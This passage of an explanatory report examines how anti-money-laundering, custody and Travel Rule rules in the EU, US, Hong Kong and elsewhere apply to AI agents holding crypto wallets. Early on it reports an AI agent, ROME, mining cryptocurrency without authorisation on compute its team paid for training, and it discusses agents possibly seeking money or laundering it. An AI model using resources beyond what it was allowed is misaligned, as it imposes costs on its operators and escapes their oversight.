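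*Let It Flow* does not name a coin, a wallet or an amount. Mining software normally needs an address for the rewards. The agent might have generated one, or copied one from an online example, in which case any coins would have gone to a stranger. The team bore the known cost because it paid for the computing power, which it had meant to use for training.

Marino and Juels draw on a theory that AI systems may come to seek money because it helps with almost any goal. ROME's mining fits this theory, and the researchers who reported it call the behaviour an "instrumental" side effect of training. They report no attempt to spend the coins, which would be better evidence that the agent was mining in order to pay for something. They also report no attempt to disguise where any coins had come from, which would turn unauthorised mining into something like laundering.

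### How much money agents move

We can learn little from these incidents about how many agents use crypto. Marino and Juels write that the number "has exploded", but they cite an opinion article from February 2025 and give no count. In August 2026, Allen and colleagues were more cautious. They wrote that crypto "lacks significant traction in the payments sector" as a whole, and asked the industry to prove with numbers that crypto serves agents better than other payment systems. Their caution is more persuasive because some of them work for blockchain companies, including Ava Labs and Offchain Labs, that would gain from more agent payments.

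Wallet companies such as Coinbase and Circle can count the agent wallets they have created, but they sell these wallets and so have an interest in a high number. Their counts can include wallets that are empty or that a developer opened once for a test. The counts also leave out agents whose operators generated a key on their own machines.

Payments over x402 are visible on the ledger when they settle individually, but a payment isn't necessarily a purchase. Someone who owns two wallets can send the same dollar back and forth between them 10,000 times, adding $10,000 to the volume while paying only fees. Traders call this wash trading when the aim is to make a market look busy. An analyst can discard payments that circle between two addresses, but the owner can hide the pattern by opening more addresses. Developers also produce valid payments when they test their software, usually without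 intending to mislead anyone.

The same figures can also be too low, because small purchases that Circle settles as net amounts do not appear separately. The x402 total also leaves out token trades, so an agent that trades $40,000 in tokens and spends $3 on computing would add only $3 to it. The ledger alone is therefore not enough to determine how much money agents control, or what share of x402 traffic is tests and wash trades.

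### Telling agents from people

Blockchain addresses don't show whether an agent controls them. Marino and Juels warn that this could hide harmful activity by agents and make it hard to judge how large the problem is. They suggest that wallet companies and exchanges look for patterns typical of agents. An address that trades at all hours and reacts within seconds is probably controlled by software, but that software may not be an AI agent, since traders used simple programs like this long before language models. An agent that makes one payment a week could easily pass for a person.

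Knowing a wallet's address also doesn't show whether the agent or its operator ordered a payment. Truth Terminal's wallet was famous as an AI's wallet, but Ayrey managed it. When a wallet company shares control of the key, its login records might show who ordered a payment, unless the operator uses the agent's login.

An investigator usually needs records from outside the blockchain to find out who decided on a payment. The Alibaba researchers could attribute the mining to ROME because they could compare the times in the firewall's alerts, the training records and the model's logs. Someone looking only at a payout address would have seen coins arriving but could not have known that an agent was responsible.

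### No confirmed case of laundering by an agent

As of December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of an agent laundering money on its own initiative. Marino and Juels warn that agents might do so, but the real incidents they describe are of other kinds. Most of the known cases involve mistakes, theft or promotion, and an operator whom the public could name or at least contact.

These cases are not a random sample. Pash and Ayrey publicised their agents, AIXBT had a large audience, and the Alibaba researchers chose to publish what they had found. An operator whose agent laundered money might not know about it, and would have good reason to keep quiet if they did. If the police traced the funds, they would probably look for a human launderer first. They could show that the agent had acted on its own initiative only if someone had kept its instructions and logs.

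The lack of reported cases is weaker evidence if such a case would be unlikely to become public. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that at least one case has occurred. Hearing of none should lower that estimate to about 2 per cent if a case would become public nine times out of ten, but only to about 18 per cent if it would become public one time in ten. These numbers are invented, but the one-in-ten assumption seems closer to the truth for an agent with its own key and no wallet company monitoring it.

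A better reason to think that such cases are rare so far is that laundering requires proceeds from a crime, and most agents work with money that an operator has given them. An agent would first have to obtain illegal funds, either through its own crime or from someone else, and then choose to hide their origin. A criminal who already has the funds can instruct an agent to move them, but then a human has initiated the laundering, even if the agent chooses every address.

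## Who counts as a regulated business or a custodian

A company that deals with an agent's money has AML duties only if the law puts it in a regulated category. For crypto, most countries build that category on the term "virtual asset service provider" (VASP), which FATF adopted in 2018. A VASP is any natural or legal person who, as a business, does at least one of these things for or on behalf of another natural or legal person:

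1. exchanging crypto for ordinary money, or the reverse
2. exchanging one kind of crypto for another
3. transferring crypto
4. safekeeping or administering crypto, or the instruments that give control over it, such as private keys
5. taking part in an issuer's offer or sale of crypto, or providing financial services for it

Banks and other businesses that FATF's standards already cover keep their existing duties and are not VASPs. FATF's *Updated Guidance* (2021) explains each phrase of the VASP definition, and FATF's *Targeted Report on Regulatory Challenges from Decentralised Finance (DeFi)* (2026) repeats the definition unchanged. The guidance does not bind governments, which write their own laws and may go further. FATF wrote the guidance before companies gave wallets to language-model agents, so applying it to these agents requires inference.

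### Why an agent cannot be a VASP

A VASP must be a natural person, meaning a human being, or a legal person, meaning an organisation, such as a company, that the law allows to own property and make contracts in its own name. An AI agent is neither, so it cannot be a VASP. FATF also does not count the software behind blockchain-based financial applications as a VASP, and it tells governments to look for the people or companies that provide a service through that software. It adds that a business keeps its duties when it automates a service, so an operator's duties remain even if its agent chose and signed every transaction.

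Regulatory requirements bind persons, and an agent that trades its operator's own money has no customers for whom it could be an intermediary. Mao and colleagues are therefore too loose in calling an autonomous financial agent "a financial intermediary (bound by regulatory requirements)". The phrase more accurately describes an operator that serves customers through an agent.

An operator could also set up a company solely to own the wallet and run the agent. The company could be a VASP, and the agent would still be its software. Andy Ayrey similarly set up a foundation for Truth Terminal's wallets, although a foundation that holds only its own tokens serves no customers.

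### Own money and customers' money

FATF uses the phrase "as a business" to leave out people who perform one of the five activities very infrequently and for non-commercial reasons. Individuals can be VASPs, so a hobbyist who trades for friends every week and takes a cut may qualify. The phrase "for or on behalf of another" excludes far more operators. If an agent makes a thousand trades a day for profit with $40,000 of its operator's own money, the operator still has no customer. In FATF's example, a company that moves crypto between its internal units is not a VASP unless it does so for somebody else.

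The seller who accepts $3 from the agent for an hour of computing is not a VASP either, because FATF excludes merchants that take crypto for goods and services. But FATF does count services that help merchants accept crypto, which may cover the facilitators that settle x402 payments. Facilitators hold no funds, but FATF reads "conducts" in its VASP definition to include actively facilitating a service as well as providing it. A facilitator could argue that it only passes on messages signed by others, like the network operators that FATF excludes. That argument is weaker if the facilitator also verifies payments for sellers and charges them for this.

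Now suppose 200 people each give the operator $200, and the agent trades the combined $40,000 for a fee. The operator is almost certainly a VASP, because it exchanges and transfers crypto for others and probably also holds the key. FATF lists services that give users access to algorithm-based trading among the business models that can qualify.

An operator might try to avoid this by selling the agent as software. If 200 buyers pay once, run it on their own computers and keep their own keys, the seller probably has no AML duties, because FATF generally excludes developers who only create or sell an application. That changes if the seller runs all 200 agents on its own servers, adjusts their trading rules and takes a tenth of the profits. In unclear cases, FATF suggests that governments ask who profits, who can change the rules and who could shut the service down. Here the answer to all three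 is the seller, even though each buyer's money stays in a separate wallet.

### Users and money transmitters in the United States

In the United States, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, interprets the AML rules for crypto businesses. Its 2013 guidance defines three roles. A user obtains virtual currency to buy goods or services. An exchanger trades it for ordinary money or other virtual currency as a business. An administrator issues a virtual currency and can withdraw it from circulation. Exchangers and administrators are generally money transmitters, which must register with FinCEN, run an AML programme and report suspicious activity, while users have none of these duties.

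An operator whose agent buys computing is a user. That definition does not obviously fit an operator whose agent trades for profit, but FinCEN told a company in a 2014 ruling that investing in virtual currency strictly for its own account did not make it a money transmitter. That company had human managers, but the ruling's reasoning depends on whose money the company invests, not on who picks the trades.

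The operator with 200 customers, by contrast, appears to be transmitting money under US regulations if it takes customers' tokens into its own wallet and sends them to traders, to sellers or back to the customers. The regulations define money transmission as accepting value from one person and transmitting it to another person or place. Nearly every state also requires money transmitters to have a licence, and the states do not all define the business in the same way.

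An operator that manages securities for clients may have to register as an investment adviser with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). US rules exclude firms that the SEC registers and examines from the category that includes money transmitters. FinCEN wrote a separate AML rule for investment advisers in 2024 but postponed its start from 2026 to 2028. Until then, a large registered adviser could have fewer AML duties of its own than a small operator without SEC registration, though the bank or broker that holds the clients' assets would still have to check the adviser.

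FinCEN's 2019 guidance applies the same law to particular business models. A hosted wallet provider receives, stores and sends crypto for its customers, so it is a money transmitter. The owner of an unhosted wallet deals with the blockchain directly and remains a user when paying for things on their own behalf. To sort wallet companies into these categories, FinCEN looks at four facts:

- who owns the value
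- where it is stored
- whether the owner deals directly with the payment system
- whether the company has "total independent control" over the value

FinCEN's guidance also treats a bitcoin cash machine as a mechanical extension of the company that owns and operates it, so the company is the money transmitter. FinCEN applies the same reasoning to blockchain programs that accept and transmit value, and says the definition of a money transmitter can cover the program, its owners or operators, or both. This goes further than FATF, which does not count software as a VASP. The difference probably has little practical effect, since a program cannot register or pay a fine. An agent with a known operator is more like the cash machine than the blockchain program.

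### The EU's ten services

The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), adopted in 2023, covers ten types of crypto service, including custody, exchange, running a trading platform, transfers for clients, advice and portfolio management. A business that offers any of them to clients on a professional basis needs authorisation, and EU law imposes AML duties on authorised providers. Firms already operating when the rules took effect had until 1 July 2026 at the latest to obtain authorisation.

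MiCA reserves authorisation for legal persons and certain other undertakings, so an agent cannot obtain it, and a private individual probably cannot either. An operator that trades its own $40,000 has no clients and does not need authorisation. An operator that trades for 200 customers might be providing portfolio management, which MiCA defines as managing portfolios client by client at the manager's discretion. If the agent pools the customers' money, the business looks more like an investment fund, which falls under separate EU rules. Holding the key for customers also puts the operator in the custody category.

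MiCA requires at least €50,000 of capital for portfolio management and €125,000 for custody. Even the lower figure is more than the funds the agent manages. An operator this small would have a strong reason to leave the keys with its customers. That may be safer for them, but it also removes a business that would have checked their identities.

MiCA's preamble excludes companies that provide only the hardware or software for non-custodial wallets. It also excludes services that are fully decentralised and have no intermediary.

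### What Dubai's regulator has said about AI trading

None of the definitions above mentions AI agents, but the general counsel of Dubai's Virtual Assets Regulatory Authority (VARA), Ruben Bombardi, has addressed AI trading systems. He told Mathew (2026), in *Crypto regulation*, that a licensed firm remains "fully responsible" for the design, testing and control of any such system it deploys, even one bought from another company. Before deployment, the firm must show that it has tested and approved the system. While the system runs, competent staff must monitor it, with risk limits and a way to switch it off. After an incident, the firm must be able to reconstruct what happened, tell VARA and protect the affected clients.

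Bombardi gave these answers in an interview, so they are not the text of a rule. They concern firms that already have a licence and do not settle whether someone who gives an agent a wallet needs one. That depends on the activity, as it does under FATF's definition. For licensed firms, the requirements would rule out some designs in practice. A firm would have difficulty showing that it had an effective off switch if only the agent could use its key and the firm could not stop it.

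### What a custodian has to do

Custody rules mainly protect customers against theft, loss and the bankruptcy of whoever holds their money. They matter for AML because a custodian is usually a regulated business that must know its customers. MiCA defines custody as safekeeping or controlling crypto, or the means of access to it such as private keys, on behalf of clients.

A custodian under MiCA must sign an agreement with each client and keep a register of what each client owns. It must hold clients' crypto at different blockchain addresses from its own crypto, so that its creditors cannot claim clients' crypto in a bankruptcy. It needs procedures for returning the crypto, or the key to it, as soon as possible. If the custodian loses a client's crypto through an incident attributable to the custodian, it owes the client up to the crypto's market value at the time of the loss.

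These duties are demanding for the operator with 200 customers. The blockchain shows only one balance of $40,000, so the operator needs a separate register that credits each customer with $200 and is updated after every trade. If the agent sends $15,000 to a stranger by mistake, the register must show that $25,000 is left, or $125 per customer, and the operator may have to make up each customer's missing $75. The operator also must not let the agent pay its computing bills from the customers' wallet unless the agreement says customers bear this cost.

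The US custody rule for investment advisers applies to those that are registered with the SEC or required to be, and it covers clients' "funds or securities". An adviser has custody if it holds these assets, directly or indirectly, or has authority to obtain possession of them. It must generally keep them with a qualified custodian, such as a bank or broker, and an independent accountant must usually make a surprise check each year. In September 2025, SEC staff said they would not object to advisers using certain state-chartered trust companies as custodians for crypto.

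An agent with an operator-held key does not fit this arrangement. If the operator is a registered adviser and the wallet holds clients' securities, the operator has custody but is not a qualified custodian. The operator could instead leave the assets with a qualified custodian and let the agent only send trading instructions, but the agent would then no longer control the wallet. The rule would rarely apply to a business with $40,000, because advisers managing less than $100 million generally register with a state instead of the SEC. An operator whose agent trades only tokens that are not securities may not be an investment adviser at all.

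### When a company holds one share of the key

Most disputes about custody concern wallets in which nobody holds the whole key. In a 2-of-2 arrangement, either the customer or the wallet company can block a payment. In a 2-of-3 arrangement where the company holds only a backup key, it can neither make nor block a payment on its own.

FATF defines control as the ability to hold, trade, transfer or spend crypto, and says this ability need not be unilateral. A company may have control even if a payment also needs somebody else's key, depending on how much influence the company has. This points towards regulating a company that holds one key in a 2-of-2 arrangement, where both keys are needed to make a payment. But in its discussion of transfers, FATF accepts that a company may not be providing a covered service if the customer keeps unilateral control at all times, unless the company actively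 facilitates the transfer.

Coin Center, an American lobby group for crypto users and developers, called these passages "vague and inconsistent", according to *FATF's updated guidance on virtual assets and DeFi*. It concluded that they probably exclude companies that hold only a backup key. That reading seems right for the 2-of-3 wallet. The criticism is fairer for a 2-of-2 wallet, because the phrase "depending on the extent of the influence" leaves each country to decide how much influence is enough.

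FinCEN gave a more definite answer in 2019. A company that only adds a second key to the owner's key is not a money transmitter, because it does not accept and transmit value. It becomes one if it records the money in its own accounts, if the owner cannot deal with the payment system directly, or if it has total independent control. Under this test, a company that can block every payment may still have no duty to examine any of them.

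Hong Kong may reach the opposite result. In December 2025 its government and securities regulator published plans for a custodian licence. According to the law firm Charltons' summary, *FSTB and SFC Conclude Consultation on Licensing Regime for Virtual Asset Custodians*, any company that can unilaterally transfer its clients' crypto will need one. For companies that split keys, the regulators will also consider whether clients can independently access and manage their crypto at all times. In a 2-of-2 arrangement, the company cannot transfer the crypto alone, which weighs against requiring a licence, but neither can the client, which weighs towards requiring one.

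Another law firm, Reed Smith, resolves this in favour of regulation in *FSTB and SFC consult on proposed licensing regimes for virtual asset advisers*. It reads the proposal as requiring a licence for companies whose clients cannot move their crypto without help, for example because they need a recovery kit from the company, but not for companies whose clients can move everything without support. As of January 2026, the authorities intended to introduce a bill later that year, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *Hong Kong Concludes Consultations on Regulation of Virtual Asset Dealing* (2026).

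We can apply these tests to the agent wallets that Coinbase and Circle sell, but our conclusions are inferences from the companies' descriptions, not a regulator's decision. Both companies say they cannot spend a customer's money alone, so under FinCEN's approach they have a good argument that these products do not make them money transmitters. The argument is weakest on whether the owner deals with the payment system directly, because the agent normally reaches the blockchain through the company's servers. Under Hong Kong's approach, much would depend on whether the operator could still move the money if the company went offline, which it could do if it had already exported its key but not if it relied on the company to sign.

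MiCA refers to "controlling" the means of access without specifying whether one share of a key is enough. A custodian under MiCA may pass crypto on only to another authorised custodian, so an operator that serves EU customers has to know whether its wallet company counts as one. The wallet company's description of its product as non-custodial does not settle whether it is a custodian under MiCA.

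A company can also be regulated for one product and not for another. Coinbase is the custodian of the exchange accounts behind Coinbase for Agents, and it has to identify the account holder whether a person or an agent sends the orders. The same agent could log in to Coinbase's Agentic Wallet with only an email address.

### When only an enclave holds the key

When an enclave holds the key, no person can sign, so it is hard to identify a custodian. FATF excludes cloud providers that supply only infrastructure, which probably covers the company that hosts the server. It also excludes companies that only check whether signatures are accurate. The hardware manufacturer has an even weaker connection to the payments. The agent's program has control in the ordinary sense, but it is not a person.

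If the money belongs to the operator, there is no custodian, because nobody is holding it for somebody else. If the money comes from 200 customers, regulators would probably look first at the operator that launched the service. FATF considers that launching such a service brings VASP duties even if the service later runs automatically, especially if the provider continues to set parameters, keeps an administrative key or collects fees. An operator that takes a tenth of the profits would therefore probably be a VASP, even though it cannot sign payments.

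Such an operator should assess the risks and take measures against them before launch. If an enclave holds the key, the operator may be unable to add safeguards later, such as checks on who is depositing money or where a payment is going.

The answer is less clear if the operator has abandoned the agent, collects no fees and cannot change the program. FATF accepts that its standards do not apply to a DeFi arrangement over which nobody has control or sufficient influence. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority has proposed a similar limit. According to the *2026 cryptoassets outlook* by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the authorisation requirements will not apply to DeFi activities that are genuinely decentralised and have no controlling person. The same reasoning could apply to an agent in an enclave, but neither body was writing about agents, and a single program on one company's server is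 hard to describe as decentralised.

It is more useful to ask who can replace the program. If the developer has arranged for a new version to take over the key, whoever can approve that version could approve one that sends all the money to an address of their choice. That person has control in FATF's sense, even if they have never seen the key. A regulator who read only the attestation of the current program might miss them, because their power comes from the rules for replacing the program.

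Custody duties would also be difficult to carry out. A MiCA custodian must be able to return clients' crypto, but the operator could not do so if the program has no withdrawal function and nobody can replace it. In that case, calling the operator a custodian would not get anyone's $200 back. It would still make it unlawful to launch the service without a licence, which would give a regulator a reason to act before customers paid in.

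Under the US custody rule, an adviser that cannot obtain the key might argue that it does not have custody because it has no authority to take possession of clients' assets. The SEC could answer that the adviser holds the assets indirectly, through a program it chose and started. That answer seems more likely to prevail, since otherwise an adviser could avoid the rule by making clients' assets less accessible.

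### The $40,000 under each arrangement

The table applies these definitions to the agent with $40,000. The entries are inferences from rules written for people and companies.

| | Provider-shared key | Operator-held key | Enclave-held key |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Operator's own money** | | | |
| Is the operator a regulated business? | Usually not | Usually not | Usually not |
| Who is the custodian? | Possibly the wallet company, depending on the country | Nobody | Probably nobody |
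| Who must check payments under AML rules? | The wallet company, if it is regulated for this product | Nobody | Nobody |
| **Money from 200 customers** | | | |
| Is the operator a regulated business? | Almost certainly | Almost certainly | Probably, if it runs the service or profits from it |
| Who is the custodian? | Probably the operator, possibly with the wallet company | The operator | Unclear, but probably whoever can replace the program |
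| Who must check payments under AML rules? | The operator, and the wallet company if regulated | The operator | The operator, if regulated, through checks built into the program |

Whether an operator has AML duties depends more on whose money it uses than on the type of key. An operator that uses its own money usually has no such duties under any of the three arrangements, whereas one that takes customers' money probably has them under all three. This is hard to supervise because the wallet looks the same from outside. A wallet company that supplies the operator with one wallet sees one customer and a balance of $40,000, and may never learn that 200 people paid in. The ledger might show 200 deposits of $200, but only if the customers paid in crypto. If they paid by bank transfer and the operator bought the tokens in one purchase, the ledger would show a single deposit.

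An operator that secretly serves customers is breaking the law in most countries, and US prosecutors have charged people with running unlicensed money transmitting businesses. But a regulator has to find the operator first. An operator that uses its own money commits no such breach. Even if it earned the $40,000 by selling stolen data, it would not be a VASP under the definitions, although laundering the money would be a crime.

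### Whether non-custodial wallet companies should have AML duties

One argument for extending AML duties to non-custodial wallet companies is that this gap gives criminals a reason to use such wallets. The companies are also an obvious place to put the duty because they deal with large numbers of users and earn money from them. In July 2023, US senator Elizabeth Warren and three colleagues introduced a bill that would have added providers of unhosted (non-custodial) wallets to the list of financial institutions with AML duties, but Congress did not pass it.

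Supporters of wider duties can also point out that the present line lets companies avoid duties by making small technical changes. Under FinCEN's guidance, a company that holds a customer's entire key is a money transmitter, but it can stop being one by giving the customer a share of the key that is required for every payment. The customer may notice no difference in the app. The company can still refuse payments and has records of each request, but it no longer has to ask who the customer is. Such a large change in duties is hard to reconcile with FATF's principle that governments should treat businesses equally when they provide similar services with similar risks.

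In its 2026 report, FATF treats anyone as a virtual asset service provider (VASP) if they give people access to a DeFi arrangement, for example through an app or website, and actively facilitate financial services there. A wallet company that only stores a key on the user's device would still not be a VASP, but one that adds a trading button or a "swap" function for agents may be, even if it never holds the tokens.

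Opponents reply that a company cannot perform duties such as freezing a wallet or refusing a payment if it does not control the funds. Senators Cynthia Lummis and Ron Wyden made a related legal argument in May 2024, telling the US attorney general that prosecuting providers of non-custodial software as money transmitters contradicted FinCEN's guidance. Other members of Congress have proposed bills to protect developers of such software.

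This reply is only partly right, because some AML duties do not require control. A company can ask for an identity document when a customer opens an account, monitor the customer's address on the public ledger, and report a suspicious payment afterward. It needs a share of the key, or at least a place in the signing process, only to block a payment before it goes through. Coinbase and Circle already screen agents' transfers against sanctions lists, so they could evidently carry out some of the other duties too.

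The reply is much stronger for a company or volunteer that only publishes wallet software. People can download the program and use it offline without opening an account, so the publisher may not know who they are or which addresses they use. A government that gave the publisher AML duties would in effect be requiring software that reports on its users. If the code is public, anyone could remove that function and share the altered copy. Honest users would lose some privacy, and their identity documents would be stored in one more database that hackers could steal.

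Wider duties might also push operators towards arrangements with less oversight. If every company that shares a key had to demand identity documents, an operator with something to hide could generate its own key instead, and would then also avoid the companies' spending limits and sanctions checks. Nobody knows how many would do this. The duty would still be of some use, because some criminals would probably stay with the convenient product, as many still use exchanges that check identities.

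FinCEN tried to avoid the problem in 2020 by proposing duties for banks and exchanges that deal with unhosted wallets, rather than for the wallets' makers. It withdrew the proposal in 2024. For agents, a more direct option would be to tie each duty to what a company can do. Companies that co-sign payments would have to identify the operator, monitor the wallet and refuse suspicious transfers, while software publishers would have none of these duties. This would cover the wallets that Coinbase and Circle sell to agent developers, but it would not change the rules for wallets whose keys the operator holds.

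## Checking identity when the wallet belongs to an agent

A business with AML duties must identify its customers, and the rules for doing so treat a customer as a person or an organisation that acts through people. But one agent's wallet may involve several people. Suppose an investor puts up the $40,000, a developer builds the agent and runs it on a rented server, and a trader tells it what to buy. The trader then opens an account at an exchange to turn some of the tokens into euros. The exchange must work out which of the three to identify.

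### The four steps of KYC

Under FATF's standards, the exchange must identify the customer and the beneficial owner, find out what the account is for, and monitor the account for as long as it stays open. Applying these standards to an agent is an inference.

The customer is whoever contracts with the exchange, here the trader. The exchange must verify the trader's identity with what FATF's *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes* (2025) calls "reliable documents, data or information from independent sources", usually a passport and a live photo. If the trader opens the account for an employer, the employer is the customer, and the exchange must also check that the trader has authority to act for it. The authority check covers any *person* who claims to act for a customer, so it does not literally apply to an agent that logs in with the trader's password.

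The beneficial owner is the human being who ultimately owns or controls the customer, or for whom somebody else carries out a transaction. The trader is using the investor's money, so the investor is probably a beneficial owner even if the trader never mentions them. If the investor is a company, the exchange has to identify the people who own or control it. EU law normally counts anyone who owns more than 25 per cent of a company, directly or through other companies. Someone who owns 60 per cent of a holding company that owns half of the investor company would qualify. Writing the code does not make the developer a beneficial owner, but the exchange would want to know if the developer can replace the program and redirect the money, because that is a kind of control.

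The exchange also asks what the account is for. The trader might answer that an agent trades tokens and will deposit about €2,000 a month. But the trader can change what the agent does by typing a sentence, without telling the exchange. The agent's spending caps and allow-list would be better evidence than that answer, because they limit what the agent can do.

Monitoring sometimes shows that an account is not what it seemed. FATF describes an Indian exchange that noticed a group of customers whose only activity was to deposit a stablecoin, sell it at once and withdraw rupees. Their internet connections pointed to Southeast Asia, and several had logged in from the same device. The exchange reached 21 of them, and the investigation found that Indians working in scam centres were sending their pay home.

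Such clues are harder to interpret when the user is an agent. Thousands of unrelated agents may connect from the same data centre, and selling at regular intervals is normal for software. In another of FATF's cases, a French exchange reported a customer who made small, frequent stablecoin transfers to one outside wallet for no obvious reason. The wallet turned out to be linked to terrorist financing. An agent that buys computing in $3 amounts also makes small, frequent payments, so an exchange needs to know whether an agent is using the account before it can judge what is unusual.

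### The Travel Rule and self-custodied wallets

KYC checks identify an exchange's own customer but not the other party to a payment. The Travel Rule is meant to fill this gap by requiring VASPs to send the names of payer and payee along with a crypto transfer, as banks do with wire transfers. The two exchanges normally pass these details through a private channel, so the blockchain still shows only addresses.

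A self-custodied wallet has no business behind it to supply or receive the details the Travel Rule requires. The regulation that applies the rule to crypto (European Union, 2023) defines an address as "self-hosted" if it is not linked to a crypto service provider or to a similar business outside the EU. An address clearly fits this definition if the agent's operator holds the key. If a wallet company shares control of the key, whether the address fits depends on whether that company counts as a provider.

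When one side of a transfer uses a self-hosted wallet, the exchange must obtain both parties' details itself, in practice by asking its customer. In the European Union, this duty has applied to transfers of any amount since 30 December 2024. For transfers above €1,000, the exchange must also take "adequate measures" to assess whether its customer owns or controls the self-hosted address.

### A transfer of 1,500 euros

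Suppose the trader tells the agent to send €1,500 in EURC, Circle's euro stablecoin, to the trader's account at an exchange in the EU. The exchange needs the following details.

| | Originator (the agent's wallet) | Beneficiary (the trader's account) |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Whatever name the trader gives | The trader's, from the KYC file |
| Blockchain address | The agent's wallet | The exchange's deposit address |
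| Account number | None | The trader's account |
| Further details | Postal address, identity document number and customer number, or else date and place of birth | None |
| Company identifier | If there is one and the customer provides it | If there is one and the customer provides it |

If any of the information is missing, the exchange must reject the transfer, return it, or ask for the missing details before letting the trader use the money.

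The correct name for the originator column is debatable. The regulation defines an originator as a person who holds the address and allows the transfer, which rules out the agent. The trader allowed the transfer, but the investor owns the money and the developer may have the key on the server. The trader will most likely enter their own name, and the exchange would have little reason to question it.

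Because the amount is above €1,000, the exchange must then assess whether the trader owns or controls the agent's wallet. The European Banking Authority's *Guidelines on information requirements in relation to transfers of funds* allow several methods. The exchange Uphold offers two of them to its European customers, who can either sign a message with the wallet's private key or send a small test payment from the wallet within a set time.

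The agent could also split a €1,500 transfer into two payments of €750, each under €1,000. The regulation's article on bank transfers adds linked payments together when applying a €1,000 threshold, but its articles on checking self-hosted addresses do not mention linked payments. An exchange should still treat obvious splitting as suspicious.

The result is different if the agent pays €1,500 to a computing company that has an account at the exchange, because the company does not own the agent's wallet. EU law does not require the exchange to refuse the payment, but the exchange must assess the risk and respond to it, for example by verifying who the payer is, asking where the tokens came from or monitoring the account more closely. A seller that accepts payments from strangers' agents may not know who the payer is.

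### What a signature proves

To check a signature, the exchange sends the trader a message containing a random number, so that nobody can reuse an old signature. The wallet signs the message as it would sign a payment, but no money moves. The exchange then checks the signature against the agent's address.

As with a payment, a valid signature proves only that someone or something used the key. The signer could be the trader, the agent acting on the trader's instructions, the developer with access to the server, or a stranger helping the trader. A criminal could pay someone with a clean record to open the account and pass on the exchange's message, then sign the message and send back the signature. The exchange would then have a genuine passport from one person and a valid signature from another.

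The type of key also affects what the exchange can learn. With a provider-shared key, the wallet company may have a record of which login requested the signature. With an enclave-held key, the trader cannot sign anything and the program may sign only payments, so a test payment would work better, by showing that the trader can get the program to pay. Even if that fails, the trader might still own the money, and the question under EU law is whether the customer owns *or* controls the address. A smart account is a contract with no private key of its own, so the exchange has to call the contract to check a signature, which some exchanges' software may not be able to do.

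The check is still useful. It stops customers from claiming a wallet unless whoever holds the key cooperates, and it gives the police the name of a person who claimed the wallet on a particular date. But the name comes from the exchange's KYC file and the customer's statement, and the signature only connects that statement to a key.

In July 2025, the industry groups Adan, Global Digital Finance and CryptoUK (2025) listed ownership checks on self-hosted wallets among the main obstacles to applying the Travel Rule and asked for transitional measures. They represent companies that pay for these checks, but the complaint is plausible for human customers, who may not know how to sign a message. An agent can sign one in a fraction of a second, though the check may reveal less about an agent than about a human customer.

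### What changes in the EU in July 2027

A new EU money-laundering regulation applies from 10 July 2027 and replaces much of national KYC law with a single text. It has no special rules for customers who act through AI agents. The Travel Rule and its €1,000 ownership check stay in force, and the new regulation keeps the duty to assess and reduce the risks of transfers to and from self-hosted addresses. The exchange would therefore handle the €1,500 transfer in much the same way.

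The new rules should make it somewhat harder to overlook the investor. They list identifying any human for whose benefit a customer carries out a transaction as a separate duty. They also lower the usual threshold for beneficial ownership from more than 25 per cent to 25 per cent or more. If four people each own exactly a quarter of the investor's company, all four will count as beneficial owners under the new test, though their shares alone don't qualify them under the present one.

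The regulation also bans exchanges from keeping anonymous crypto accounts, or accounts that use coins built for anonymity to make transactions harder to trace. The ban applies only to accounts at regulated businesses, so an agent's developer can still generate a key without giving a name.

The EU may go further. The Travel Rule regulation required the European Commission to report by 1 July 2026 on the risks of self-hosted addresses. By 30 June 2027 the Commission must also evaluate whether to impose duties on companies that make wallets, and whether to limit or prohibit transfers involving self-hosted addresses. Either measure could affect agents more than the 2027 rules do.

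### The United States and Singapore

The US Travel Rule starts at $3,000, so it would not cover the €1,500 transfer. Above that amount, an exchange that sends crypto for a customer must pass the details on to the next financial institution, but a self-custodied wallet is not one. No general federal rule requires the exchange to check who owns the wallet. The proposal that FinCEN withdrew in 2024 would have required exchanges to record the other party's name and address for transfers above $3,000 and to report those above $10,000. US exchanges must still monitor their customers and report suspicious activity, but they have more freedom than EU exchanges to decide how.

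Singapore is stricter than either. According to FATF, exchanges there should take extra measures for self-custodied wallets, such as allowing only transfers between a customer and the customer's own wallet, verifying that the customer owns it and finding out the purpose of the transfer. An exchange that applied these measures to the trader would probably accept the €1,500 only if the trader could prove ownership of the agent's wallet. The investor's stake in the money would be an obstacle if the trader disclosed it.

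Such a limit does not stop the agent from paying strangers. The trader could withdraw tokens from the exchange to the agent's wallet, which passes the ownership check, and the agent could send them to a stranger a minute later. The exchange would have a verified name for the agent's wallet but no control over that payment.

### Transfers that no business has to check

An agent may pay for most of its purchases with direct transfers between self-custodied wallets. In its March 2026 report, FATF calls such transfers inherently higher-risk because they fall outside AML duties. It warns that criminals put layers of wallets between themselves and the nearest exchange, which can monitor the wallets its customers declare but little beyond them. An agent can create those layers faster than a person can, since each needs only a new key.

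FATF reports that some countries or exchanges cap withdrawals to self-custodied wallets, verify who owns them or use software to rate the risk of the other party. Other countries refuse to license platforms that allow such transfers. These measures apply when money enters or leaves a regulated business, so they reveal little about payments that two agents make to each other between those points. If they pay in a stablecoin, its issuer can watch the payments and may report suspicious ones, but it usually doesn't know who owns either wallet.

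Some sellers of goods must also check their customers' identities. Singapore's Ministry of Law's *FATF Publications* (2026) reminds dealers in precious stones and metals that they must check customers who pay more than S$20,000 in crypto tokens. An agent that tried to buy gold there with stolen stablecoins would need a person or company to present to the dealer, even if both wallets were self-custodied. The duty depends on what the seller sells, and companies that rent out computing have no similar duty in most countries.

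In a survey FATF (2026) published in July, 58 of the 66 countries and territories that rated the risk of transfers between self-custodied wallets called it high. Only 31 of 133 said they collect and assess figures on such transfers, so many of the ratings probably rest on individual cases.

### How many countries enforce the Travel Rule

In the same survey, 91 of the 109 respondents that FATF counted for this question (83 per cent) had passed Travel Rule laws, up from 73 per cent in 2025. FATF's worldwide network has 205 members, but 58 did not answer the survey, and FATF did not put the question to those that had yet to decide how to treat crypto businesses. The 91 make up 44 per cent of the whole network. That figure is a little unfair to countries that ban crypto businesses outright and so have less need for the rule, but it is a better guide to how easily someone could find an exchange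 that the rule doesn't cover.

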